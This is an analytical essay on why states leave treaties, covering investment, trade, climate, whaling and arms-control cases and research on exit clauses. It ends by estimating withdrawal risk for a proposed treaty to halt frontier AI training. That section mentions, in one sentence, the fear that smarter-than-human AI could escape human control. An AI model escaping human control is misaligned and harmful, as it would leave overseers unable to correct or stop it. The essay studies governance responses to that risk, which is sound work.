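The timing fits a collective decision better. Members had spent years negotiating a version of the treaty with weaker protection for fossil fuels, and in November 2022 EU governments failed to agree to support it. France, Germany and Poland gave notice the next month. After the EU left, the European Commission sent formal legal letters to the sixteen EU countries that were still members, according to BTA's *EC Calls on Bulgaria to Withdraw from Energy Charter Treaty*. The sixteen included Ireland, Romania and Sweden, so their exits are also a response to EU legal pressure.

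EU governments are trying to limit the Energy Charter Treaty's 20-year sunset clause through an agreement on how to interpret the treaty. The agreement took effect on 25 June 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). It is meant to stop investors from one EU country from using the treaty against another EU country, but it cannot remove the rights of investors from countries outside the agreement, such as Japan or Switzerland.

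Seventeen EU countries still have investment treaties with Russia, and several want to end them all at the same time so that Russia can't retaliate against a single government (Powers 2026, *Bonfire of the treaties*). Lithuania ended its own in October 2025. The treaties have become a burden partly because Russian investors can use them to challenge sanctions, but governments began to object to them only after the invasion of Ukraine.

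### Why governments break trade rules and stay

Trade agreements also impose costs on particular industries, but governments seldom leave them. The World Trade Organization (WTO) had 166 members at the end of 2025 and had never lost one. With no exits in about 4,700 membership-years, the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the annual withdrawal rate is around 0.06 per cent. Only four members left its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, for reasons other than the move to the WTO: China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia, all between 1950 and 1953.

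States usually leave a regional trade agreement to join a closer one. Six states have left the European Free Trade Association and eight have left the Central European Free Trade Agreement, all to join the EU or its predecessor. In 2020, a new agreement between the same three countries replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement, from which President Donald Trump had threatened to withdraw. Political exits seem to be much less common than replacements, but they do happen. Venezuela left the Andean Community in protest at its neighbours' trade deals with the United States, and the United Kingdom left the EU.

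One reason states stay in trade agreements is that they can get relief from a burdensome obligation without withdrawing. Under WTO rules, a government can impose a safeguard (a temporary tariff or quota) if a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. It can also renegotiate a tariff ceiling or claim an exception for national security.

A government can also break the rules without withdrawing and face little penalty. If it loses a WTO case and doesn't comply, the winner may raise its own tariffs, but only enough to match the continuing harm. The loser normally pays nothing for harm already done. In March 2002 the United States put tariffs of up to 30 per cent on steel and called them a safeguard. The WTO's appeal judges ruled against them in November 2003, the EU prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American exports, and the United States removed the tariffs in December.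 Its steel industry had received 21 months of protection, and the government paid no compensation.

Leaving the WTO would be far more expensive, because the other members would no longer have to keep to their tariff limits on the departing state's exports. That would put its trade with every other member at risk, whereas breaking a WTO rule risks limited retaliation from the countries harmed.

Breaking World Trade Organization rules has carried even less risk of penalty since 2019, when the United States' refusal to approve new judges left the appeals body unable to hear cases. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by filing an appeal. In 2025 the United States raised many tariffs above its agreed limits but remained a member.

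Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, compares trade and investment treaties. Trade agreements are hard to ratify because they set exporters against industries that want protection, so by the time an agreement passes, it has organised supporters who will fight to keep it. Investment treaties usually pass with little opposition because nobody knows who will bear their costs, so they have few defenders when an investor brings an expensive claim.

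Nzelibe also argues that retaliation is often harder over investment than over trade. A country can respond to a partner's tariff increase by raising its own tariffs. But if a developing country stops protecting foreign investors, its richer partner often can't respond in kind, because few of the developing country's companies have investments in the richer country to threaten.

Both points fit the low exit rate from trade agreements, but the comparison can't separate their effects. The threat of retaliation might be enough by itself to keep states in the WTO, regardless of what happened during ratification. The Energy Charter Treaty shows the limits of the second point, since rich countries with large investments in one another's energy industries also left.

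### Emission targets and the whaling ban

Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement under the UN climate convention, is a clear case of a state leaving an environmental treaty to avoid a cost. The protocol required Canada's emissions to average 6 per cent below their 1990 level from 2008 to 2012. In 2009, Canada's emissions were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level. The environment minister, Peter Kent, estimated that Canada would have to spend about C$14 billion on foreign emission credits to comply.

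Canada gave notice of its withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect a year later, sixteen days before the target period ended. Under the one-year notice rule, Canada would still have been a party when the period ended, and in breach, if it had waited another month.

Cost alone doesn't explain Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, because no other state has left. Japan, Spain and Austria also emitted more than their targets allowed, and they bought credits to cover the difference. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined to accept new targets for the years after 2012 but remained parties. Canada had a larger gap to close than most, and a Conservative government that had opposed the protocol from the start. When that government gave notice, it had been in office for almost six years but had held a parliamentary majority for only seven months.

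In 1982, the International Whaling Commission adopted a ban on commercial whaling that took effect from 1986. The ban allows a better comparison because it placed a similar burden on several members. Under the commission's rules, a state that objected in time was not bound by it.

Norway objected to the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling, resumed commercial hunting in 1993 and is still a member. Iceland, which had not objected, left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation exempting it from the ban. Japan objected but withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure. It kept catching whales under scientific research permits, which the commission's founding treaty allows.

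Japan then had fewer alternatives to withdrawal. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's research whaling programme in the Antarctic was unlawful, and in September 2018 the International Whaling Commission voted down Japan's proposal to allow some commercial whaling. Japan gave notice that December and left on 30 June 2019, more than thirty years after the ban on commercial whaling began.

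The three countries faced much the same restriction, so differences in cost can't explain why only two left. A better explanation is whether each had another lawful way to keep whaling. If this explanation is right, compliance costs should predict exit best for treaties that offer no exemptions, safeguards or renegotiation. Three countries are too few to establish it, but the behaviour of WTO members is consistent with it.

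### The United States and the climate agreements

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice. Compliance costs are a weak explanation for either exit, because each party to the 2015 agreement sets its own emission target and faces no penalty for missing it. A president who disliked the American target could have lowered it instead of withdrawing.

The first US exit from the Paris Agreement was slow because of the agreement's waiting rules. A state cannot give notice until it has been a party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. Trump announced the withdrawal on 1 June 2017, but the government could not give notice until 4 November 2019, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election.

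Joe Biden won that election and applied to rejoin on his first day in office. The United States became a party again on 19 February 2021, after 107 days outside the agreement. If the agreement had required only a year's notice, and Trump had given it on the day of his announcement, the absence would have lasted nearly 1,000 days.

Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the real effect of the withdrawal. This is truer of membership than of policy, because Trump stopped carrying out the American target and paying into the UN's main climate fund in 2017, when the United States was still legally bound. A waiting period can therefore keep a state in a treaty after it has stopped cooperating. Such rules do not necessarily deter states from joining. In *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger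 (2020) found more signatures where notice periods were longer.

The Paris Agreement's three-year rule did not delay the second US withdrawal, because the United States had rejoined in February 2021 and only the one-year notice period still applied. Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, the UN received the notice a week later, and the exit took effect on 27 January 2026. If the next president rejoined as quickly as Biden did, the absence would last about 1,100 days, ten times as long as the first.

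The United States is also moving to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992), the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, under the January 2026 memorandum on international bodies. No state has left it before. The convention requires a year's notice, so the United States will remain a party until at least January 2027.

This exit could be harder to reverse than the others. Only parties to the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still be valid or whether rejoining would need a new two-thirds vote.

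### Rising costs and new governments

The next table sets the prominent exits from ICSID and the environmental agreements against the last change of ruling party.

| Exit | Cost beforehand | Ruling party changed | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia, ICSID | Likely claims over nationalised gas | Jan 2006 | May 2007 |
| Ecuador, ICSID | Large oil claims | Jan 2007 | Jul 2009 |
| Venezuela, ICSID | About 20 pending claims | Feb 1999 | Jan 2012 |
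| Honduras, ICSID | $10.8 billion claim | Jan 2022 | Feb 2024 |
| Canada, Kyoto | C$14 billion to comply | Feb 2006 | Dec 2011 |
| Iceland, whaling | Ban since 1986 | Apr 1991 | Dec 1991 |
| Japan, whaling | Ban since 1986; proposal rejected in 2018 | Dec 2012 | Dec 2018 |
| United States, Paris | No binding target | Jan 2017 | Nov 2019* |
| United States, Paris | No binding target | Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 |

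*Announced in June 2017; the agreement did not allow earlier notice.

In six of the nine cases, a new party had come to power within the two and a half years before the government gave notice or announced the exit. If ruling parties change every seven years on average, about a third of states would have a government that new at any given time, so six of nine is more than expected by chance. However, the cases are well known rather than randomly chosen, and two of the six are United States withdrawals from the same agreement.

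States can leave a treaty without a change of government when costs rise or when a group of states decides to leave together. In eight of the twelve states that have left the Energy Charter Treaty, the same party had led the government for at least five years when the state gave notice. These eight include France, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Similarly, South Africa began ending its investment treaties in 2012 under the party that had governed since 1994.

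Haftel and Thompson provide the only statistical evidence on arbitration claims and party change together. Treaties were more likely to be renegotiated if either member's government had moved between left and right since the treaty took effect, and arbitration claims still predicted renegotiation after controlling for this. Neither a transition to democracy nor a change in the two countries' relative wealth had a detectable effect. The models treat claims and party change as separate influences, so they can't show whether a new government reacts more strongly to a claim than an old one.

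Rising cost is a moderate predictor. It roughly doubled the rate at which states renegotiated investment treaties, but that rate was very low to begin with, and most governments that faced claims kept their treaties. A new government also makes exit more likely, and in the United States it was enough to lead to exit without any large legal cost. The risk is probably highest when costs have risen, a new government has taken office, and the treaty offers no easier way to reduce the burden.

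New governments also reverse exits, but states have rarely rejoined a treaty because its costs fell. Ecuador signed the ICSID convention again in June 2021, a month after a pro-business president took office, although investors could still bring claims against it. The United States rejoined the Paris Agreement under Biden, although the agreement's requirements had not changed. An exit that follows a change of government may therefore last only until the next change. Japan, by contrast, left the whaling commission under a long-established ruling party and has not returned.

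## Studies of treaty design and whether exit clauses invite exit

Negotiators choose the terms for leaving a treaty, though they can't control who will govern a member state in twenty years or how burdensome the treaty will be for it by then. An exit clause could make departures more common by giving governments an easy and lawful way out. It could also help a treaty last, because a state that knows it can leave has less reason to break the rules.

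Helfer describes exit clauses as a form of insurance with a drawback. If leaving is easy, states join more readily and may accept deeper obligations, but partners who expect departures put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, some states never join, and others break the treaty when it becomes unexpectedly burdensome. Most research explains why states choose a particular clause, and much less tests the clause's later effects.

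### What a random sample of treaties contains

Koremenos (2016), in *(Re)discovering the continent*, drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty series. One team of coders recorded the problem each agreement was meant to solve and another recorded its terms, so that knowing the problem could not influence how coders read the text.

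Most agreements have a withdrawal clause, and 96 per cent allow some kind of flexibility. Most also have an end date, including over 80 per cent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. About half provide for settling disputes, including fewer than a third of environmental agreements and about twice that share of human rights agreements.

The earlier sample of 142 agreements provides the clearest comparison of exit clauses by subject. Human rights agreements almost always had an exit clause, while more than half of security agreements did not.

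Differences in exit clauses don't match the pattern of exits. States rarely leave security treaties, which often have no exit clause, but they have never left any of the UN's core human rights treaties, five of which have one. No member has left the World Trade Organization, which has an exit clause, while the United States has left the World Health Organization, whose constitution has none. An exit clause is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for exit, though it could still affect how likely exit is.

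### When states make leaving hard

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, argue that states fit a treaty's exit clause to the problem the treaty is meant to solve. In an enforcement problem, each member gains by cheating while the others comply, as when one country overfishes a shared stock. In a commitment problem, a government will later be tempted to break a promise it wants others to believe now. For example, it may promise not to seize foreign factories, then want to seize them once investors have built them.

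Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, writes that treaties with enforcement problems tend to have longer notice periods, and those with commitment problems tend to have longer waiting periods before a state may give notice. Peacock and colleagues point out that Koremenos and Nau's result on notice periods comes from 86 agreements, 24 of them environmental.

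Long notice periods are meant to keep a state from gaining by leaving a treaty suddenly. Suppose a member of a fisheries treaty could earn an extra $5 million a year by exceeding its quota while the others kept to theirs. If it can leave at once and the others need a year to respond, it earns the extra $5 million. If it must give a year's notice, the others can raise their own catches on the day its exit takes effect, and it loses that advantage. This works only if the state obeys the treaty until the notice period ends, or if the others can see that it doesn't.

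A notice period should deter exits that pay off only if the state can act before other members respond. It should do little to deter a government with a lasting objection, which loses only time by waiting. Japan, for instance, waited out the two years' notice required by the Washington Naval Treaty. Koremenos and Nau's evidence shows which treaties have long notice periods, but not whether those periods reduce exit. In the International Criminal Court cases, the notice period mattered mainly because a new government or a court cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect.

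Huikuri and Shim coded the exit clauses of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties. Some allow termination at any time. Others first bind both states for an initial period of five years to several decades. The strictest allow notice only during a set window, and a state that misses it is bound for another full term.

To compare these clauses, Huikuri and Shim calculated an "effective commitment period", the number of years a treaty would stay in force if a state gave notice the day after ratifying it. They found that democracies that export capital obtained longer periods when the country receiving the investment was less democratic, but found no such pattern for autocratic exporters.

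Their explanation is that the same clause binds both sides. A rich democracy wants to restrain a government that might seize its companies' property, but it also wants to stay free to change its own laws. Germany's phase-out of nuclear power and Australia's rules on plain cigarette packaging both led to expensive investor claims. A democratic exporter therefore accepts a long commitment mainly when it distrusts its partner.

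Huikuri and Shim think that easy exit clauses do not necessarily make exit more likely, but do affect when it happens. For example, South Africa announced in September 2012 that it would not renew its treaty with Belgium and Luxembourg, and the treaty's term meant it could leave in March 2013. Their view is reasonable, but their main analysis explains which clauses states write, so it is weaker evidence about which treaties states later end.

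### Exit clauses as protection for weaker members

States may also want an exit clause because they expect to lose votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, studied international organisations founded between 1945 and 2014. Of the 264 in their main comparison, 146 (55 per cent) had an exit clause in their founding treaty.

| How the organisation decides | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
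|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
| Majority vote | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted votes | 48 | 37 | 77% |

A state without a veto to block decisions that hurt it can still threaten to leave, and an exit clause makes that threat easier to carry out. *Insuring the Weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, 2024), which covers organisations founded up to 2005, concludes that vetoes and exit rights are substitutes. Organisations whose founders were more unequal in power were more likely to have such safeguards, according to The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*.

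The draft's model shows how an exit clause can matter even if nobody uses it. Suppose a weak state gains 10 from membership and would face a penalty of 4 for leaving without a legal right to do so. The stronger members could then adopt policies that take up to 14 from it, because leaving would still be no better than staying. That would leave the weak state 4 worse off than if it had never joined, so it would refuse to join. With a legal right to leave without penalty, it could lose at most 10 to those policies. Daßler and colleagues therefore warn against inferring that an unused clause has no effect.

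In the same model, an exit clause can also invite exit. The danger to the treaty is greatest when members can benefit from the others' restraint after they leave. Suppose membership is still worth 10 to a state, but leaving while the others stay bound is worth 12. If leaving unlawfully carries a penalty of 4, exit is worth 8, so the state stays. If an exit clause removes the penalty, exit is worth 12 and the state leaves.

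The European Union's exit clause illustrates both effects. Before the 2004 enlargement, the countries about to join, supported by Britain and Denmark, campaigned for the clause as protection against later policy changes. Britain later became the only member state to use it. Daßler and colleagues think the clause probably made Brexit easier.

An earlier finding was that states were about twice as likely to leave organisations that could bind them by majority vote. Their table shows that such organisations also have exit clauses more often, so either feature could account for part of any apparent effect of the other.

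If exit clauses reassure states, they should also affect who joins. Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental agreements, mainly using signatures from 2004 to 2014, and found that longer notice periods go with more signatures. Few of the agreements had long notice periods, so the result depends on a small group.

States were also more likely to sign if they had already signed other agreements with the same type of exit clause. Peacock and colleagues suggest that the same officials advise on many treaties and come to prefer wording they know. Both results are about signing, so a treaty that gains more signatories this way might still lose members at the usual rate.

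### Precise rules and independent bodies

A treaty's obligations may matter more than its exit clause. Bang-Jensen studied "legalisation", meaning how precise and binding a treaty's rules are and how much authority it delegates to courts or other bodies. Bang-Jensen identified these features in a large set of treaty texts using supervised machine learning, in which software learns from labelled examples.

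Precision and delegation both significantly increased the likelihood of exit. This may be because a government can claim to be following a vague rule whatever it does, but cannot easily do so if the rule is exact and an independent body applies it. Strong obligations, and dispute settlement procedures in particular, may have lowered the likelihood of exit. A dispute procedure lets a government pursue its objection before it leaves.

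The link between precision and exit may partly reflect subject matter. Koremenos found that the average economic agreement is far more precise than the average human rights agreement, and states leave economic agreements relatively often. Precise technical rules also go out of date faster, which would lead states to denounce more treaties just to clear away obsolete ones. A test limited to unilateral exits within one subject would be more convincing.

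Researchers disagree about whether an international organisation's authority affects members' decisions to leave. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that it always has, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link.

The evidence on dispute settlement is weaker still. States that already trust each other may be more willing to accept a dispute procedure, in which case their trust could explain why they stay. Military alliances that also covered trade or territory ended in violation less often, but the same caution applies.

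### Treaties and executive agreements

Researchers can also study the effect of form by comparing two kinds of American agreement. A "treaty" in the American sense needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement is equally binding under international law but needs only ordinary legislation or the president's own authority. If the harder procedure signals a stronger commitment, treaties should last longer than executive agreements.

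Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a survival study of 7,966 US agreements, found that treaties tended to last longer than executive agreements. An executive agreement made in 1982 had a 50 per cent chance of breaking down by 2012, compared with 15 per cent for a treaty. If the risk was constant over those thirty years, it was about 2.3 per cent a year for executive agreements and 0.5 per cent for treaties, a hazard ratio of more than 4. The difference remained after Nyarko controlled for the president, subject, partner country and degree of divided government.

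"Breaking down" here means that an agreement disappeared from *Treaties in Force*, the US government's list of its current agreements. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that many agreements drop off the list because they expired as planned. Nyarko's model doesn't control for how long the parties meant the agreement to last.

Koremenos gives the example of food aid to Taiwan. The United States made four agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967 to sell it surplus farm goods, changing the products and amounts each time. Cooperation lasted even though each agreement was temporary, so counting the end of each one as a failure would be a mistake.

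Koremenos examined the 76 agreements in the random sample that involved the United States. Executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They also more often dealt with matters where the benefits could change unpredictably, such as commodity prices, and a fixed term is most useful in those cases.

This is a strong objection, but it doesn't disprove Nyarko's result. Koremenos shows that planned duration differs between the two types of agreement, but doesn't add it to Nyarko's survival model to see how much of the gap in survival would remain. Some of that gap may still come from the commitment that Senate approval signals.

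Either way, the study can't show how often the agreements ended in withdrawal, because it also counts expiries and replacements as breakdowns. The 2.3 and 0.5 per cent are better read as upper limits on that rate.

### Strict clauses and shallow promises

States choose the terms of their treaties, which complicates all these studies. If states write strict clauses where they most fear exit, a simple comparison can make those clauses appear to encourage exit even when they deter it.

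Suppose that, without a strict exit clause, risky treaties would lose 1 per cent of their members a year and safe ones 0.2 per cent. A strict clause halves the rate, but states include one in every risky treaty and in none of the safe ones. The treaties with strict clauses will then lose 0.5 per cent of their members a year and the others 0.2 per cent. A researcher who did not know which treaties were risky would wrongly conclude that strict clauses made exit two and a half times as likely.

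Huikuri and Shim's results suggest this is a real danger, since democratic exporters obtained longer commitments from the governments they trusted least. Control variables help only if they measure what the negotiators knew about each other.

States also choose how much to promise. In the 1990s, some scholars argued that governments usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations, so enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that most treaties ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

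Their analogy is a school board member who compares orchestras in two districts. One district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, yet its orchestras make no more mistakes than the other district's. The board member concludes that rehearsals are useless, not noticing that the orchestras that rehearse less have switched to easier music. Researchers make the same mistake when they count violations without measuring how much a treaty demands.

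Downs and colleagues call the missing measure depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent is stable if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishment. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

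If countries could credibly threaten only two periods of retaliation, they would agree to a cut of about 5 per cent and keep to it. Their perfect record would not show that they would also keep to a 30 per cent cut. This argument about compliance also applies to exit, because a government gains little by leaving a treaty that requires little of it.

Several well-known agreements look shallow by this standard. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required those cuts.

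Downs and colleagues considered the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms reduction (START) deeper, and described the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious of all arms control agreements. At least one member withdrew from each of these treaties except START, which expired in 2009. Four treaties are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if deep treaties lose members faster. If they do, low average exit rates would be a poor guide to how often states leave demanding treaties.

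A treaty's depth can also change after states sign it. Downs and colleagues doubted that the arms treaties of the late Cold War were as deep as they looked, because the Soviet Union was already changing. Limits that were easy for Moscow to accept at the time became more burdensome later.

Nzelibe likewise observes that treaties made with overwhelming consensus, such as investment treaties, have often proved fragile. States can avoid only the burdens they foresee, so they sometimes readily sign treaties that later become hard to keep.

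### The reply from the rational design school

Koremenos belongs to the rational design school, which treats the terms of a treaty as deliberate solutions to the problems its members face. On this view, the link between strict clauses and risky treaties is evidence that clauses matter. For instance, governments bargained hard over how long the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty should last, and they would have had little reason to do so if its terms had no effect.

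The random sample also gives some reason to doubt that treaties are generally shallow. Just over half of the agreements provide for monitoring, and almost half of those on economics and human rights contain formal punishments. Koremenos finds that agreements usually include a punishment when members would gain by cheating and a punishment is needed to prevent it. International organisations help monitor 63 per cent of disarmament agreements, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements.

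Koremenos adds that a treaty's long duration is a poor sign of serious commitment. The 1962 coffee agreement had a fixed term and limited how much each exporter could sell. Its members could accept their quotas because they would be able to renegotiate them, and Brazil's share of exports fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent between the 1962 and 1983 agreements. Koremenos argues that the coffee agreement required more of governments than the UN convention on racial discrimination, which has no end date.

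The reply makes a convincing case that expiry and flexibility are often part of how cooperation works, so studies should not count them as failure. It is less convincing as evidence that strict exit clauses keep members in, because it shows only that negotiators expect the clauses to work, and they could be wrong. Peacock and colleagues' findings also suggest that governments sometimes accept wording simply because they have used it before.

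The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Downs and colleagues also expect deeper agreements to need more enforcement, citing the World Trade Organization, which cut tariffs further than its predecessor and made retaliation much easier to authorise. Koremenos devotes an appendix to selection bias, because a sample of agreements that took effect omits those that states failed to conclude.

### What a sound test would need

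A good test would compare treaties whose exit clauses differ for reasons unrelated to the risk of exit. Drafters' habits might produce such differences. If two similar environmental treaties have different notice periods only because their drafters copied different models, comparing their exit rates would be much more informative than comparing a treaty between friendly states with one between rivals.

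Treaty dates could also help show whether exit clauses invite exit. When India decided to end dozens of investment treaties in 2016, some of its treaties may still have been within their initial terms while others had passed them. Researchers could follow both groups for twenty years to see whether the locked-in treaties survived or only ended later. The study would need to be long because a waiting rule can delay withdrawal without preventing it, as the Paris Agreement's did with the first American withdrawal.

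Researchers would also have to measure depth separately from compliance, for example by projecting each member's emissions or arms spending from pre-treaty data. They should count violations as well as withdrawals, because a clause that makes lawful exit harder could lead governments to break the treaty instead. They would also need to put expiries, replacements and housekeeping denunciations in separate categories.

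Exits are so rare that a study would need a large sample to test whether exit clauses affect them. Suppose states leave treaties with easy exit clauses once in every 2,000 membership-years, and strict clauses halve that rate. A study with equal numbers of membership-years in each group would need about 65 independent exits, or about 170,000 membership-years, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Clustered withdrawals, such as those from the Ottawa convention, are not independent and would raise the number further.

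The data on international organisations, with about 200 withdrawals since 1945, are probably large enough to test whether exit clauses invite exit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas have also recorded which founding treaties contain such clauses. It is harder to find enough organisations whose founders chose their exit clauses for reasons unrelated to how likely members were to leave.

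## What the rates imply for an agreement to halt frontier AI training

Frontier AI training means the very large computing runs that produce the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties to halt it, mainly because they fear that AI smarter than people could escape human control. Governments are far from signing one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Huizhong Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Their presidents also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

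A treaty to halt frontier AI training has no record of withdrawals, so any forecast has to use rates from other agreements. How well those rates apply depends on what the treaty would require and how a member could leave it.

### What the proposals say about leaving

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under this draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Members would also open large clusters of AI chips to inspection and stop research that makes AI more capable. The halt could last for decades.

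Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration and lets a state leave on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". This is ordinary arms control wording, but the rest of the article goes beyond anything Scher and colleagues readily found in earlier treaties. During the notice period, the departing state must give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members can still take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

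A state could therefore leave the treaty but could not resume frontier training. A government that wanted to train again would gain little by giving notice, and might prefer to break the treaty, secretly or openly. The terms are also less credible against the two most important members, the United States and China, than against small ones. If either left, the other would have to remove the chips from a nuclear-armed rival.

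*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a conditional halt, under which training stops only once an agreed warning sign appears. AI safety institutes, mostly government bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a computing threshold. If they found that a model "poses unacceptable risk", member states would have to ensure that its developer paused work on it. *Article IV*, from an earlier version of MIRI's draft, has a similar trigger. An international agency could order a pause in one training run or a whole class of them.

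Scholefield and colleagues propose no terms for withdrawal. They list provisions rather than draft a full treaty, so the omission may not be a deliberate attempt to bar exit. If a finished treaty also lacked withdrawal terms, members could argue for years over whether the Vienna Convention let them leave.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) concentrates on how such an agreement should end. It recommends a five-year computing limit, during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing it. If the members can't agree on those conditions, they can extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could withdraw because of extraordinary events "with 4 months' notice".

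Finke chose a four-month withdrawal period by imagining a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had a withdrawal clause, and Japan used it, so its success is weak evidence for leaving one out.

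### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases whose rate a forecaster takes as a starting point. The largest class for a halt agreement is treaties on all subjects, and states would leave a halt through the same legal mechanism. Members leave these treaties unilaterally about once in every 1,000 to 4,300 membership-years. But most of these treaties require little of their members and can continue after a member leaves, so their rates probably understate the risk to a halt.

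Arms control treaties are closer in subject to a halt on AI training, because their members give up a capability that a rival might build. But the average withdrawal rates for the large ones mostly describe states that never wanted the weapon. The better comparison is with treaties in which every member was pivotal, meaning that its departure alone would defeat the treaty's purpose.

Of six small treaties of this kind, four lost a member (the Washington, Anglo-German, Anti-Ballistic Missile and INF treaties) and two, START and New START, expired without a withdrawal. Counting only the United States and Russia as members of START, the six had four exits in about 245 membership-years, or 1.6 per cent a year. With so few exits, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 4.2 per cent. If Russia's suspension of New START counts as an exit, the rate is about 2 per cent. The set is also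 hand-picked, and adding minor two-party treaties that nobody left would lower the rate.

Military alliances resemble a conditional halt because they require members to make a sacrifice only if a particular event occurs. The alliance data also include violations, which would matter as much as formal exits if a state could train in secret. In peacetime, violations ended about 2 per cent of two-member alliances a year, or about 1 per cent per member. The main difference is that allies promise to fight, whereas members of a halt would promise not to do something profitable.

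None of the three classes fits well enough to use alone. A withdrawal rate of 1 per cent a year seems the most reasonable starting point for a pivotal member of a halt agreement, with 0.1 per cent as an optimistic case and 2 per cent as a pessimistic one. This is a judgement, and someone who thinks a halt would work like the Chemical Weapons Convention could defend a much lower rate.

### Five pivotal states over ten years

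Only the United States and China are clearly pivotal today, since they do most frontier AI development. Countries that make advanced chips or chipmaking machines, such as South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, might be pivotal too. The table therefore assumes five pivotal states that decide independently and have the same constant withdrawal rate. Five states over ten years make 50 membership-years, so at a rate of 1 per cent a year the chance that none leaves is 0.99^50, or 61 per cent.

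| Yearly rate per state | Basis | None leaves in 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | High end for unilateral exits from treaties | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | Peacetime violations of alliances | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | Small arms control treaties | 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 2.9% | 1% raised for changes in power and institutions | 48% | 23% | 5% |

The last row uses Leeds and Savun's finding that alliances were 1.88 times as likely to end early after a change in a member's power and 1.53 times as likely after a change in its political institutions. Multiplying 1 per cent by both ratios gives 2.9 per cent. Nobody has tested whether these ratios, which come from alliances, hold for this different kind of treaty.

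The row is also pessimistic in two ways. It assumes that all five states have already undergone both changes on the first day. If the changes came halfway through the ten years, the chance that none leaves would be 37 per cent. The 1 per cent base rate is also already an average over alliances with and without such changes, so multiplying it counts part of their effect twice.

The number of pivotal states matters about as much as the withdrawal rate. If only the United States and China were pivotal, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaving each year, the chance that neither would leave in ten years would be 82 per cent. A treaty would therefore be more robust if the other members could replace a chip-making state that left.

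Contagion matters less here than for large treaties, because the first pivotal exit would defeat the halt. Only 222 of Schmidt's 572 unilateral exits were the first from their treaty, which suggests that even the 0.1 per cent rate is too high for treaties in general. For a given exit rate, shared shocks would also slightly improve the halt's chance of lasting, because clustered exits leave more ten-year periods with none.

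### When a conditional halt takes effect

If an agreement requires states to halt training only when a warning sign appears, a state might remain a member for years while giving up almost nothing, then refuse to stop when the sign appears. The closest evidence is on wartime allies, who kept 74.5 per cent of their commitments between 1816 and 1944. If five states each had that probability of complying, independently of one another, the chance that all five would comply is 23 per cent.

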